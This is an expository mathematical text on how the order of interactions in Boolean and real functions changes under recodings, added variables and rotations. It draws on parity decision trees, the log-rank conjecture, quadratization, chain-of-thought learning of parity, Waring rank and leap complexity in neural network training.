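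### Parity trees and the log-rank conjecture

Sparsity and parity tree depth both stay the same under linear recodings, and sparsity gives a lower bound on depth. A tree of depth D divides the strings into at most 2ᴰ groups, and the function that marks a single group is a sum of at most 2ᴰ parities. The sparsity s is therefore at most 4ᴰ, so the depth is at least ½ log₂ s. Whether every function of low sparsity has a shallow tree is a well-known open problem.

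The problem comes from the study of communication. Alice holds a string x, Bob holds a string y, and they want to compute f(x ⊕ y) while exchanging as few bits as possible. The answers form a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. The rank of this table, which is the number of linearly independent rows, equals the Fourier sparsity of f. In what is now called the log-rank conjecture, Lovász and Saks proposed in 1988 that for any such two-party problem, the number of bits exchanged need not exceed some fixed power of the logarithm of the rank, up to a constant factor.

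For problems of the form f(x ⊕ y), called XOR functions, Alice and Bob can follow a parity decision tree. Alice sends the parity of her bits, then Bob adds the parity of his and sends back the answer, so each question takes two bits. Hatami, Hosseini and Lovett proved that the depth is at most a constant times the sixth power of the number of bits Alice and Bob need to exchange. The conjecture for XOR functions is therefore equivalent to the claim that the depth is bounded by a power of log s.

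*Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture* (Tsang, Wong and colleagues, 2013) approaches the problem by lowering the function's algebraic degree in stages. Each stage uses a batch of parity questions chosen so that the remaining function has a lower degree whatever the answers are. The bound on the number of questions contains a power of the logarithm whose exponent grows with the degree, so it settles the conjecture only for functions of constant algebraic degree.

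In November 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4ᵈ log ‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions*, removed the growing power. Let A be the spectral norm. Zhang proves that a batch of at most 2^(2j−3)·log₂ A questions lowers the degree from j to j − 1 or less, for every j from three upward. At degree two, log₂ A questions leave a parity or its negation, and one last question finishes the job. Fixing the answers to some questions never increases the spectral norm, so the original value of A serves at every stage and the logarithms do not multiply. Since log₂ A is at most ½ log₂ s, adding up the batches for a function of algebraic degree k ≥ 2 gives

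depth ≤ 1 + (2^(2k−1) − 5)/6 · log₂ s

For degree two, the bound is 1 + ½ log₂ s, which is the exact depth. It gives the eleven questions that the inner product requires. For degree three, the bound is 1 + 4.5 log₂ s. Zhang developed the proof with help from the AI model GPT Astra.

The result proves the conjecture for XOR functions whose algebraic degree is at most a constant times log log s, but the degree can be as high as log₂ s, so a wide range remains open. Without an assumption about the degree, the best known bound on the depth is a constant times √s, which is exponentially larger than any power of log s. O'Donnell and others found functions whose depth grows at least as fast as (log₂ s)^1.63, so depth cannot be proportional to log s. For two-party problems in general, Pabbaraju proved a gap with exponent two in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026). Zhang ends by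 asking whether the conjecture might be false, perhaps even for XOR functions.

A proof would show that low sparsity and shallow parity trees are roughly the same property, but low order would remain a different one, because a function can have a shallow parity tree without having low order in any linear basis. Tsang, Wong and colleagues cite an example due to Zhang and Shi, a function of n bits that has a parity tree of depth at most log₂ n + 4. In every linear basis, a tree for this function that tests only single variables needs a depth of at least n/4. The depth of such a tree is at most a constant times the fourth power of the order, so the function's order grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n in every linear basis. Its sparsity is at most 256n², so the lower bound that sparsity gives on the order d is at most about log₂ n + 5.

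### Arbitrary recodings

Now allow every one-to-one recoding. Such a recoding rearranges the entries of the truth table without altering them, so the number m of strings on which f is true stays the same. Since every rearrangement counts as a recoding, f can turn into any other function that is true on m strings. Nothing else about a single true/false function survives, and this gives an exact formula for its order:

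**If 2ᵛ is the largest power of two that divides m, then n − v is the lowest order that a non-constant true/false function of n bits can reach.**

No recoding can make the order lower than n − v. When the output is written as 0 or 1, the constant term of the Fourier expansion is the average output, m/2ⁿ. If the function has order r after some recoding, all its weights are multiples of 1/2ʳ, by the substitution used for the sparsity bound. The constant term is one of these weights, so m is a multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ʳ. Then n − r is at most v, so r is at least n − v.

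Some change of variables gives f order n − v. If m = 2ᵛq with q odd, there is a function of the first n − v bits that is true on exactly q of their 2ⁿ⁻ᵛ settings. Each setting occurs in 2ᵛ of the n-bit strings, so this function is true on m strings, and a change of variables can turn f into it. Its order is at most n − v because it depends on at most n − v bits.

For a balanced function, which is true on exactly half of all strings, m is 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the lowest order is one. Every balanced function is thus a single variable in some recoding. For the majority of three bits, one such recoding is

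y₁ = majority(x₁, x₂, x₃), y₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₃, y₃ = x₂ ⊕ x₃

Two different strings with the same y₂ and y₃ are opposites, and opposite strings have opposite majorities, so the recoding is one-to-one. In the new variables, however, the individual votes are complicated. For example, x₃ = y₁ ⊕ y₂y₃, which has order three.

The AND of n bits is true on only one string, so its order is n under every recoding. The inner product on twenty bits is true on 2¹⁹ − 2⁹ strings, which is 2⁹ times an odd number, so a recoding can lower its order from twenty to eleven.

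These exact values can change greatly when a single entry of the truth table changes. For the parity of twenty bits, changing one of the 1,048,576 entries makes m odd and raises the lowest order from one to twenty. Most of the measures that linear recodings preserve are equally sensitive. The altered function has sparsity 2²⁰, and its Fourier dimension, algebraic degree and parity tree depth are all twenty. Only the spectral norm changes little, rising from 1 to just under 3, and changing one entry can never move it by more than 2.

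If we tolerate a few wrong outputs, divisibility no longer limits how far an arbitrary recoding can lower the order. Rounding m to the nearest multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ changes it by at most half of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so we need to change the output on at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of the strings. The new count is divisible by 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so by the formula some recoding gives order k or less.

Consider a function that is true on 30% of its inputs. The nearest eighth is 25%, so changing 5% of the outputs is enough to bring the function down to order three in some recoding. For order ten, the nearest multiple of 1/1024 is about 29.98%, so changing 0.02% of the outputs is enough. These numbers are the same for twenty input bits or a million, because they depend only on the base rate, the share of inputs on which the function is true. For the inner product, changing 512 of the roughly one million outputs makes the function balanced, and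 it is then a single variable in some recoding. No linear basis could bring even a tenth of the inner product's variance down to order five.

Linear and arbitrary recodings differ in how much information they can hold. For twenty bits, a linear recoding takes 400 bits to write down as a matrix, and an arbitrary one takes about 19 million. The truth table of a function of those twenty bits takes about a million, so an arbitrary recoding has ample room to store the whole function. If a function has order one after an arbitrary recoding, the recoding itself may compute the function.

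More properties stay the same when one recoding is applied to several functions at once. For two true/false functions, the recoding preserves the number of strings on which both are true, on which only one is true, and on which neither is true. Any two different variables of a recoding agree on exactly half of all strings, but majority and x₁ agree on three quarters. So no recoding makes both of them single variables, although either can be one separately.

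A nonlinear recoding can give order one to no more functions than a linear recoding can. More than 2^1,048,565 functions of twenty bits are balanced, and each could become a single variable under some recoding, but any one recoding can do this for only twenty of them and their negations. Giving a twenty-first function order one requires adding a variable.

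## What happens when variables may be added and not only replaced?

A recoding of twenty bits always produces twenty variables, but a dictionary of features has no fixed size. It can contain the twenty bits, their parity and any other functions of them. We can therefore give any single true/false function of the bits order one by adding the function itself to the dictionary.

Adding a variable also avoids the trade-off of recoding. If we keep x₁ and add the parity as a twenty-first variable, both have order one. But the new feature must still be computed from the bits, and a dictionary that gives many functions a low order may have to be enormous. The variables are also no longer independent, so one function can have several expansions of different orders.

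### Parity as a chain of pairs

We can add the parity in steps, with one new variable at each step. Let z₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, then z₃ = z₂ ⊕ x₃, and so on up to z₂₀ = z₁₉ ⊕ x₂₀, which is the parity of all twenty bits. In ±1 notation, with Z₁ = X₁, each step is Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁Xᵢ, an interaction of order two between earlier variables. This replaces the twenty-way interaction with nineteen two-way interactions. For n bits, the chain needs n − 1 new bits, including the parity itself.

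*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), a theoretical study of written reasoning in language models, arranges the same kind of steps in a tree. The first round combines the bits in pairs, the second combines the results in pairs, and so on. This still takes n − 1 new bits, but twenty bits need only five rounds instead of nineteen steps.

The same trick works for every true/false function, because a circuit of two-input logic gates can compute any of them. Each gate's output is a function of two earlier bits, so its order is at most two. Once we allow intermediate bits, we can no longer use the order to tell easy functions from hard ones, so we use the number of intermediate bits instead.

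For most functions this number is large. In a circuit with 30,000 gates on twenty input bits, each gate computes one of 16 functions and takes its two inputs from at most 30,020 bits, so there are at most (16 · 30,020²)^30,000 such circuits, or about 2^1,012,400. There are 2^1,048,576 true/false functions of twenty bits, so fewer than one in 2^36,000 has a circuit of this size. Parity is a rare exception that needs only nineteen gates.

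### Learning parity through written steps

Language models can write down intermediate results before they answer and use them in later steps, which is called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Parity is a convenient test of how much this helps, because the order of the problem is known exactly both with and without the intermediate results.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The input is a string of d random bits, and the target is the parity of k of them. The transformer has to learn which k bits determine the target, and with d = 64 and k = 32 there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

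Training normally works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For parity, this direction contains almost no information about the target, because any two different parities are uncorrelated and the gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever one is the target. The gradient's variance across the possible targets is at most a bound on the squared size of the model's own gradients, divided by the number of targets. Kim and Suzuki prove that small errors in the gradient can then hide the target. If k grows in proportion to d, a learner that sees only the final answers may do no better than always answering 0, halfway between the two possible answers, even after a number of steps that grows as a power of d. The limit comes from the training method, since Gaussian elimination, which treats the samples as a system of equations,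 finds the parity from about d samples in about d³ steps.

The outcome changes when the training data include the k − 1 two-bit parities of the tree. Kim and Suzuki grade the model on every step and supply the correct earlier steps as input, which is called teacher forcing. A single weight update is then enough, with somewhat more than d² samples. For the step that computes X_m from two earlier variables, the gradient contains the average of X_m·X_a·X_b over the samples for every pair a and b. This product is 1 on every sample for the right pair, while the average is usually close to 0 for other pairs. With d = 64 and k = 32, the last step has 4,371 pairs to compare, instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets.

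In the experiments, one-layer transformers were trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with k = 8, 16 or 32. For k = 32, the results after 350 passes through the data were as follows.

| Training | Result for k = 32 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Error stuck at 0.5, the value for always answering 0; more layers did not help |
| All steps graded, model builds on its own earlier steps | Steps improve, final answer never does |
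| All steps graded, correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |
| All steps graded, later steps blocked until earlier ones are informative | Solved, one level of the tree at a time |

The network was simpler than a real language model. Its attention depended only on the positions of the bits, and a fixed function turned the average of two bits into their product, so training only had to discover which two variables to combine. Whoever wrote the intermediate steps also already knew which 32 bits were relevant. The experiment therefore shows that parity is easy to learn with the right intermediate variables, but not how a learner would find them unaided.

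*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes globality as a general measure of this kind of difficulty. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the input. For the parity of k out of n bits, with k at most n/2, the globality is k. If the model writes down the running products X₁, X₁X₂, X₁X₂X₃ and so on, each step needs only two earlier tokens and the globality falls to two.

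Globality differs from order. The majority of 101 bits has order 101, but any one of its bits agrees with it about 54% of the time, which gives a learner something to start from. Low-order terms in the expansion help learning even when high-order terms are present. Token counts also matter. The number of 1s, in effect an added variable, determines the parity of all n bits, and Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer could learn this function directly.

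It is conjectured that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task exactly when the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. So far, only one direction has been proved, for a single task about cycles in graphs. Gradient descent fails on that task, even when the model has a scratchpad for intermediate variables but no examples of which ones to compute.

Models trained with good intermediate steps can also fail on longer inputs. In a graph task, a model with a full scratchpad was perfect on the number of steps it was trained on but failed on twice that number. Abbe and colleagues therefore restricted each step to using only the question and the result of the previous step. With this design, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55 bits. An earlier method, using a model with 128 billion parameters, generalised from 8 to 20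 bits.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with teacher forcing learns the parity of a whole string, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for that task with written steps than without them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that, given a sufficiently detailed chain of thought, a model can efficiently learn not only parity but any true/false function that a computer can compute efficiently.

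Revealing even one bit can lower the order of an interaction. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a model must produce a long sequence in which nearly every bit depends on a three-bit parity. Revealing one of the three bits leaves a parity of order two. According to a conjecture that the paper cites, common types of network need at least on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ training steps to learn a parity of order k, where d is the number of input bits. With a thousand input bits, the conjectured minimum is about a million steps for order three and a thousand for order two.

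A transformer can also learn to compute the intermediate parities without writing them out. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, train a transformer with L = log₂ k layers in L stages, during which the hidden layers gradually take over the written steps. The number of samples needed still grows only as a power of the input length. After training, the parities could in principle appear as dictionary features inside the network. Whether language models actually have XOR features is a separate, empirical question.

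### Quadratization

Researchers in optimisation add variables for a different purpose, which is to find the bits x that minimise a function f. Good methods exist when f has order two. A quadratization of f is a function g of order two, in the original bits x and some added bits, whose minimum over the added bits is f(x) for every x. Minimising g over all its bits therefore also minimises f.

*Quadratic reformulations of nonlinear binary optimization problems*, by Anthony, Boros and colleagues, describes Rosenberg's original method. In 0/1 notation, the method takes a product xy that occurs in a term with three or more variables, replaces it everywhere with a new bit z, and adds the penalty xy − 2xz − 2yz + 3z, multiplied by a large number M.

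| x | y | Penalty if z = 0 | Penalty if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In all four cases the penalty is 0 if z = xy and at least 1 otherwise. If M is large enough, a wrong value of z always adds more to the total through the penalty than it can remove from the other terms, so the minimum occurs at z = xy. The penalty has no terms above order two, so we can repeat the step until no higher-order term remains. For x₁x₂x₃x₄, replacing x₁x₂ with z and x₃x₄ with u leaves zu plus two penalties, all of order two.

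For a product of twenty bits, this method adds 18 new bits, and a better one by Ishikawa adds nine. The negative product −x₁x₂⋯x₂₀ needs only one new bit, z. If s is the number of 1s among the twenty bits, the negative product equals the minimum of z(19 − s) over z, because 19 − s is −1 when all twenty bits are 1 and is never negative otherwise.

Parity needs at most ten added bits for twenty inputs. The companion paper *Quadratization of Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014) gives a formula that we can write as the minimum of

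s² + 4z₁(1 − s) + 4z₃(3 − s) + … + 4z₁₉(19 − s)

Each zᵢ should be 1 when s is greater than i. For s = 3 the formula gives 9 − 8 = 1, and for s = 4 it gives 16 − 12 − 4 = 0. The added bits record whether the number of 1s is more than one, more than three, more than five, and so on, and none of them is a parity.

Bits of this kind can even make parity additive. Let tᵢ be 1 if at least i of the twenty bits are 1. Then

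parity = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) − 2(t₂ + t₄ + … + t₂₀)

because the second bracket counts the complete pairs among the 1s. A dictionary with these thirty features gives parity order one without containing it.

Most functions need many added bits. Anthony and colleagues prove that some functions of n bits need at least 2^(n/2) − n − 1 added bits, and that almost all functions need a number of the same magnitude. The proof rests on counting weights. If m added bits are enough, the best value of each is a fixed function of x, so f is a constant plus a weighted sum of single bits and pairs from a list of N = n + m bits. Such a sum has 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 weights, including the constant. A real-valued function of twenty bits has 1,048,576 values, all free to vary, so for almost all such functions N must be at least 1,448, and at least 1,428 of those bits are new. With a shorter list, each choice of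 new bits covers a negligible part of all functions, and there are only finitely many choices.

We do not need many more than that. We can divide the twenty bits into two halves and add the product of every set of two or more bits within a half, which makes 2,026 new bits. Any product of the original bits is then a product of at most two bits, original or added. Anthony and colleagues warn against treating the exponential bound as bad news, because almost every function of n bits has 2ⁿ terms before any bits are added, and the number of added bits is only about the square root of 2ⁿ.

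The lower bound also holds if f is a weighted sum of pairs of arbitrary bits, with no minimisation. In that setting it concerns real-valued functions, since a true/false function could itself be one of the bits. *All 4-variable functions can be perfectly quadratized with only 1 auxiliary variable* (2019) observes that one function can have several quadratizations with the same number of added bits.

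### One dictionary for many functions

Adding one feature per function is cheap for one function and expensive for a large class. Suppose a dictionary of two-valued features is to make every parity of n bits additive. An additive function of N such features is a constant plus a weighted sum, so all the additive functions together form a space of dimension N + 1 at most. The 2ⁿ parities, counting the constant, are linearly independent, because no parity is a weighted sum of the others. Hence

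N ≥ 2ⁿ − 1

and the list of all non-constant parities reaches this bound. For twenty bits it has 1,048,575 entries. (The restriction to two values is essential. One feature with 2ⁿ values could record the whole string, and every function would have order one in it.)

Limiting the class to low orders helps less than one might hope. To make all parities of up to three out of 1,000 features additive, a dictionary needs

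1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 = 166,667,500

features. If interactions of order two are acceptable, far fewer are enough. Divide the 1,000 features into two halves and add the parity of every pair within a half, which makes 250,500 features in total. Any three features include two from the same half, so every three-way parity becomes a product of one added feature and one original.

A dictionary that only has to approximate the parities saves little. Take any N features and consider, for each non-constant parity, the share of its variance that the best weighted sum of the features explains. After subtracting their averages, the features span at most N perpendicular directions, each a function with variance 1. The share that one direction explains of a given parity is its squared Fourier weight on that parity, and these squares add up to 1 over all parities. The explained shares therefore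 add up to at most N, and

average share explained ≤ N / (2ⁿ − 1)

A dictionary needs at least 996,147 features to explain 95% of the variance on average across all parities of twenty bits, only 5% fewer than it needs to represent them exactly. By the same argument, a dictionary of a million features explains at most 0.6% of the variance on average across the 166,667,500 parities of up to three out of 1,000 input features.

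*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) proves a more general version, which also covers randomly chosen dictionaries and functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. Hsu traces the basic argument to at least 1993 and names a very similar theorem in *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020). An older type of bound also limits the size of the weights. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that N bounded features with a weight vector of length B cannot do well on certain problems built from k-bit parities unless √(2N)·B is comparable to 2ᵏ. For a million features and k = 21, B must be around 1,500.

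All these bounds assume that the dictionary is fixed before the target is known. Hsu applies them to kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of functions that don't depend on the target. To guarantee an average squared error of ε on every parity of d bits, such a method needs at least (1 − ε)·2ᵈ training examples. A neural network can adapt its features to the target during training, as the networks with written steps did. So a small dictionary can make the functions one network computes additive, but no small dictionary can do this for all the functions that networks might compute.

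### When features determine one another

Suppose a dictionary contains a, b and c = a ⊕ b. In ±1 notation C = AB, so the same function has order two when we write it as AB and order one when we write it as C. There are also infinitely many mixtures, since

AB = (1 − t)·AB + t·C

holds for every number t. The proof that a Fourier expansion is unique relied on independent bits, for which the product ABC averages to zero. Here ABC is always 1.

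One way to restore a single answer is to take the lowest order of any expression that is correct on all inputs that can occur. Filmus and Ihringer (2018), in *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas*, use this definition for restricted sets of inputs. It makes AB a function of order one, and the AND of a and b too, because

AND(A, B) = (1 − A − B + C)/4

Adding one redundant feature, c, brings the AND below order two, which no linear recoding could do. Choosing the lowest order is still a convention, and it doesn't show what a network computes. Two networks might give identical outputs on every input even though one reads c directly and the other combines a and b. A researcher could tell them apart by changing c alone, but this creates combinations that no input produces, such as a = b = c = 1.

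Partial redundancy has a milder effect. Suppose c equals a ⊕ b in 95% of cases, whatever the values of a and b. All eight combinations of a, b and c can now occur, so the expansion is unique again and AB has exact order two. But the average of ABC is 0.9, so C alone explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance of AB. The first-order residual is therefore 19%, compared with 100% in a dictionary without c.

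More generally, if M different combinations of N two-valued features can occur, each can be written as a row containing a 1 for the constant followed by the N feature values. Every function on these combinations is additive exactly when the M rows are linearly independent in ordinary arithmetic, because only then can a choice of weights produce any M values. This is possible for at most N + 1 combinations. The features a, b and c reach this maximum, with four combinations of three features.

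Any function of mutually exclusive features is also additive. If exactly one of N features is active on each input, as with labels for the language of a text, there are N combinations and their rows are linearly independent. Any function f is then the sum of the terms f(i)·xᵢ, where f(i) is the output when feature i is active. The product of two such features is always 0, so it could have any weight without affecting the output. This additivity follows from the features being exclusive, so it isn't evidence of how simple the network is.

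A function can also look additive because it was tested on too few inputs. With a million features and 100,000 prompts, the prompts' feature vectors may well be linearly independent, in which case some additive function fits the responses perfectly, whatever the network computes. A good additive fit is evidence of low order only if it also predicts responses to inputs that were not used to fit it.

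Filmus and Ihringer study slices, the sets of n-bit strings with exactly k ones. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations produce such strings, though some sets of k features may never occur. On a slice the parity of all n bits is constant, so its order falls from n to zero. When k = 1, every function is additive, as above. But for k between 2 and n − 2, a true/false function of order one depends on at most one variable, as it does when all strings are possible.

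A similar result holds for higher orders. If k and n − k are both large enough compared with the order d, a true/false function of order d can depend on no more variables on the slice than on the full set of strings. Low order therefore still restricts a function strongly when the inputs are mildly constrained.

Which variables interact can still be ambiguous. When exactly two of four features are active, the first two are both active exactly when the last two are both inactive, so

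x₁x₂ = (1 − x₃)(1 − x₄)

This function has order two on the slice, but two researchers could correctly report different interactions, one between the first two features and the other between the last two.

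## Does the same dependence hold for continuous features?

Dictionary features vary in strength, and each one is a direction in a space of activations. The natural changes of variables are linear maps, which make each new variable a weighted sum of the old ones, with real weights. A rotation is a linear map that replaces one set of perpendicular axes with another and preserves lengths. Other invertible linear maps can also stretch the space or change angles.

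A function of real variables has order r or less if it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most r variables. For independent inputs, the counterpart of the Fourier expansion is the ANOVA decomposition, which has one term for each set of variables. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) reviews this decomposition. Each term averages to zero over each of its variables, and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the function. On bits, the term for a set S is w(S) times the parity over S.

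### Total degree and order

The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. For ±1 bits, total degree equals order because X² = 1, so no variable needs an exponent above one. For real variables, the two can differ. The monomial xyz has total degree three and order three, but x⁵ has total degree five and order one.

Every invertible linear map preserves a polynomial's total degree, for the same reason that linear recodings of bits preserve the algebraic degree. A term with k variables has a total degree of at least k, so a polynomial of degree d has order at most d in any linear coordinates.

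Below that ceiling, the order can change. The simplest case is

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

which has order two in x and y but order one in the rotated variables u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, where it equals (u² − v²)/2. The total degree is two in both cases. Conversely, x₁²⁰ has order one, but a rotation can turn x₁ into a weighted sum of twenty variables, and the twentieth power of that sum contains the product of all twenty.

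Unlike recodings of bits, rotations can be gradual. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the product becomes

xy = ½ sin 2θ · (u² − v²) + cos 2θ · uv

If x and y are independent standard Gaussians (normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1), so are the rotated variables u and v. The share of variance above order one is then cos² 2θ, which falls from 100% at θ = 0° to 50% at 22.5° and zero at 45°. Gaussians are a special case, because rotating other independent variables usually makes them dependent.

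For smooth functions there is an exact condition, similar to the one for linear recodings of bits:

**A smooth function becomes additive under some rotation exactly when its matrices of second derivatives at all points commute with one another.**

A function is additive in given coordinates exactly when its mixed second derivatives are zero everywhere, so that its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal at every point. A single rotation can make every matrix in a set of symmetric matrices diagonal exactly when the matrices all commute with each other.

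A polynomial of degree two has the same matrix at every point, so it always meets the condition. With 1,000 features, a single rotation can remove all 499,500 pairwise products at once, whatever their weights. Even the ring of four spins, which no linear recoding of bits could make additive, is additive in two perpendicular directions:

X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ + X₃X₄ + X₄X₁ = ((X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)² − (X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄)²)/4

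The new variables are no longer bits, since each of the two sums can take five values.

For Gaussian inputs, total degree also limits how much of the variance a rotation can move into interactions. A rotation preserves both the Gaussian distribution and the set of polynomials of degree k or less, so the best polynomial approximation of degree k explains the same share of the variance in all rotated coordinates. For k = 1, that approximation is linear, so it is additive in any coordinates. For the ReLU function max(0, x), which many neural networks use, the best linear approximation explains 73% of the variance, so the first-order residual is at most 27% after any rotation. The exact order can still be as high as the number of variables. For xy, the best linear approximation explains none of the variance, which is why the residual could range from zero to 100%.

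### Products as sums of powers

A product of three variables is additive in four directions:

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

To check this, we can add up what each cube contributes, including the minus signs.

| Term | (x + y + z)³ | −(x + y − z)³ | −(x − y + z)³ | −(−x + y + z)³ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| x²y | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
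| xyz | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The right-hand side stays the same when we permute x, y and z, so all other terms cancel in the same way.

Four directions in three-dimensional space cannot be independent, and here x + y + z is the sum of the other three. So the identity adds a redundant variable, which no rotation does. Three directions are not enough. Suppose xyz were additive in three independent directions u, v and w. Multiplying all inputs by t multiplies xyz by t³, so each term would have to be a multiple of a cube:

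xyz = au³ + bv³ + cw³

If a, b and c are all nonzero and the three directions are linearly independent, the first derivatives of the right-hand side are all zero only at the origin, while those of xyz are also all zero at (1, 0, 0). If any coefficient is zero or the directions are linearly dependent, moving in some direction never changes the right-hand side, but xyz has no such direction.

Longer products need many more directions. *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials* (Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita, 2011) gives the smallest number of powers needed to write any product of variables as a sum when complex coefficients are allowed. *A New Bound for the Waring Rank of Monomials* (Han and Moon, 2021) gives a bound for real coefficients that is exact if at least one variable has exponent 1. For a product of k different variables, the number is 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 4 for xyz and 524,288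 for twenty variables.

If the twenty variables are ±1 bits, however, one direction is enough for any function. The weighted sum X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃ + … has a different value for each string, so it identifies the string. Almost every direction also separates the inputs in any finite set. But the function of that one variable may have to rise and fall a million times, and it would be useless for predicting the response to a new input.

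For polynomials in general, *Maximum Waring ranks of monomials* (2013) states the relevant fact: powers of linear forms (weighted sums of the variables) span all polynomials whose terms have the same total degree. Splitting a polynomial into parts of equal degree, we can therefore write it as a sum of functions of one direction each. **Every polynomial is additive in some finite set of directions.**

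The number of directions needed depends on the degree of the polynomial and on whether the same directions must work for every polynomial. Polynomials in 1,000 variables whose terms all have degree three form a space of dimension 167,167,000. A fixed dictionary that makes all of them additive needs exactly that many directions, since each direction contributes only its own cube. If we choose the directions separately for each polynomial, each cube has 1,000 adjustable coefficients, so nearly all of these polynomials still need at least 167,167 directions, whereas 1,000 are enough for any polynomial whose terms all have degree two.

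### Networks with one hidden layer

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where each neuron j forms a weighted sum wⱼ·x of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed function σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Each term depends on a single direction. The network is therefore additive in the inputs to its neurons, whatever it computes.

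Consider a network that computes the parity of twenty 0/1 bits. Let s be the number of 1s and write R(t) = max(0, t). Then

parity = R(s) − 2R(s − 1) + 2R(s − 2) − … − 2R(s − 19)

For s = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for s = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The network has twenty neurons, all of which take their input from the same direction, s. Its output has order twenty in the bits and order one in the neurons' inputs.

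With enough neurons, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Knowing that a network is additive in its neurons' inputs therefore tells us almost nothing about the function. The number of neurons and the directions of their input weights are informative, but the order of interaction is not. A deeper network is also additive in the neurons of its last hidden layer if its output is a weighted sum of that layer.

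### Leap and isotropic leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) show in *SGD learning on neural networks* that a function's order matters less than another quantity for how easily the function is learned. They study networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh example at every step, on targets that depend on a few unknown variables out of d.

Their measure, the leap, depends on which terms the target's expansion contains. Arrange the terms in a sequence and count how many new variables each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts in the best possible sequence. For ±1 bits,

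z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

has leap one, because each term adds one variable to those before it. The single term z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap four. Both functions have order four. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors and exceptional choices of the coefficients, SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps for leap L, and about d steps for leap one. By contrast, they prove that the number of samples a kernel method needs grows at least as fast as d raised to the total degree.

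In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons was trained on 100-bit inputs. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen variables. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, as the network learned one term after another. The target has order fourteen but leap five, and the network needed on the order of d⁴ steps to learn the last term.

For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. As with parities of fair bits, multiplying two different terms gives a product that averages to zero. A new variable counts toward the leap as many times as the degree of its polynomial, so He₃(z₁) has leap three although its order is one.

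This leap depends on the coordinates, which is a problem because neither a Gaussian distribution nor a network with randomly oriented initial weights has preferred axes. The training time must be the same however we rotate the target. Abbe and colleagues therefore define the isotropic leap as the largest leap that the target has in any rotated coordinates. Their example is

h = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂

which has leap one, since the product adds no new variable. In the coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, we have z₁ + z₂ = √2·u₁ and z₁z₂ = (u₁² − u₂²)/2, so

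h = √2·u₁ + ½He₂(u₁) − ½He₂(u₂)

The rotation that makes h additive also raises its leap to two, because u₂ then occurs only in a term of degree two. The paper prints the coefficients 1, 1/√8 and −1/√8, which belong to h/√2, but a constant factor does not affect the leap.

The worst rotation determines how long training takes because it separates what the network has learned from what it has not. At first, the gradient mainly reflects the linear part of h and turns the neurons' weights towards z₁ + z₂. The network has then found only one direction in the plane of z₁ and z₂, although in the original coordinates it appears to have found both variables. h is even in the other direction, u₂, so a neuron with no weight on u₂ has no gradient in that direction. Training has to amplify whatever small weight on u₂ the neuron had by chance. Almost any other rotation hides this difficulty, because both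 new coordinates then have a linear term. In this example the conjectured slowdown is only a power of log d, but an isotropic leap of three would require about d² steps.

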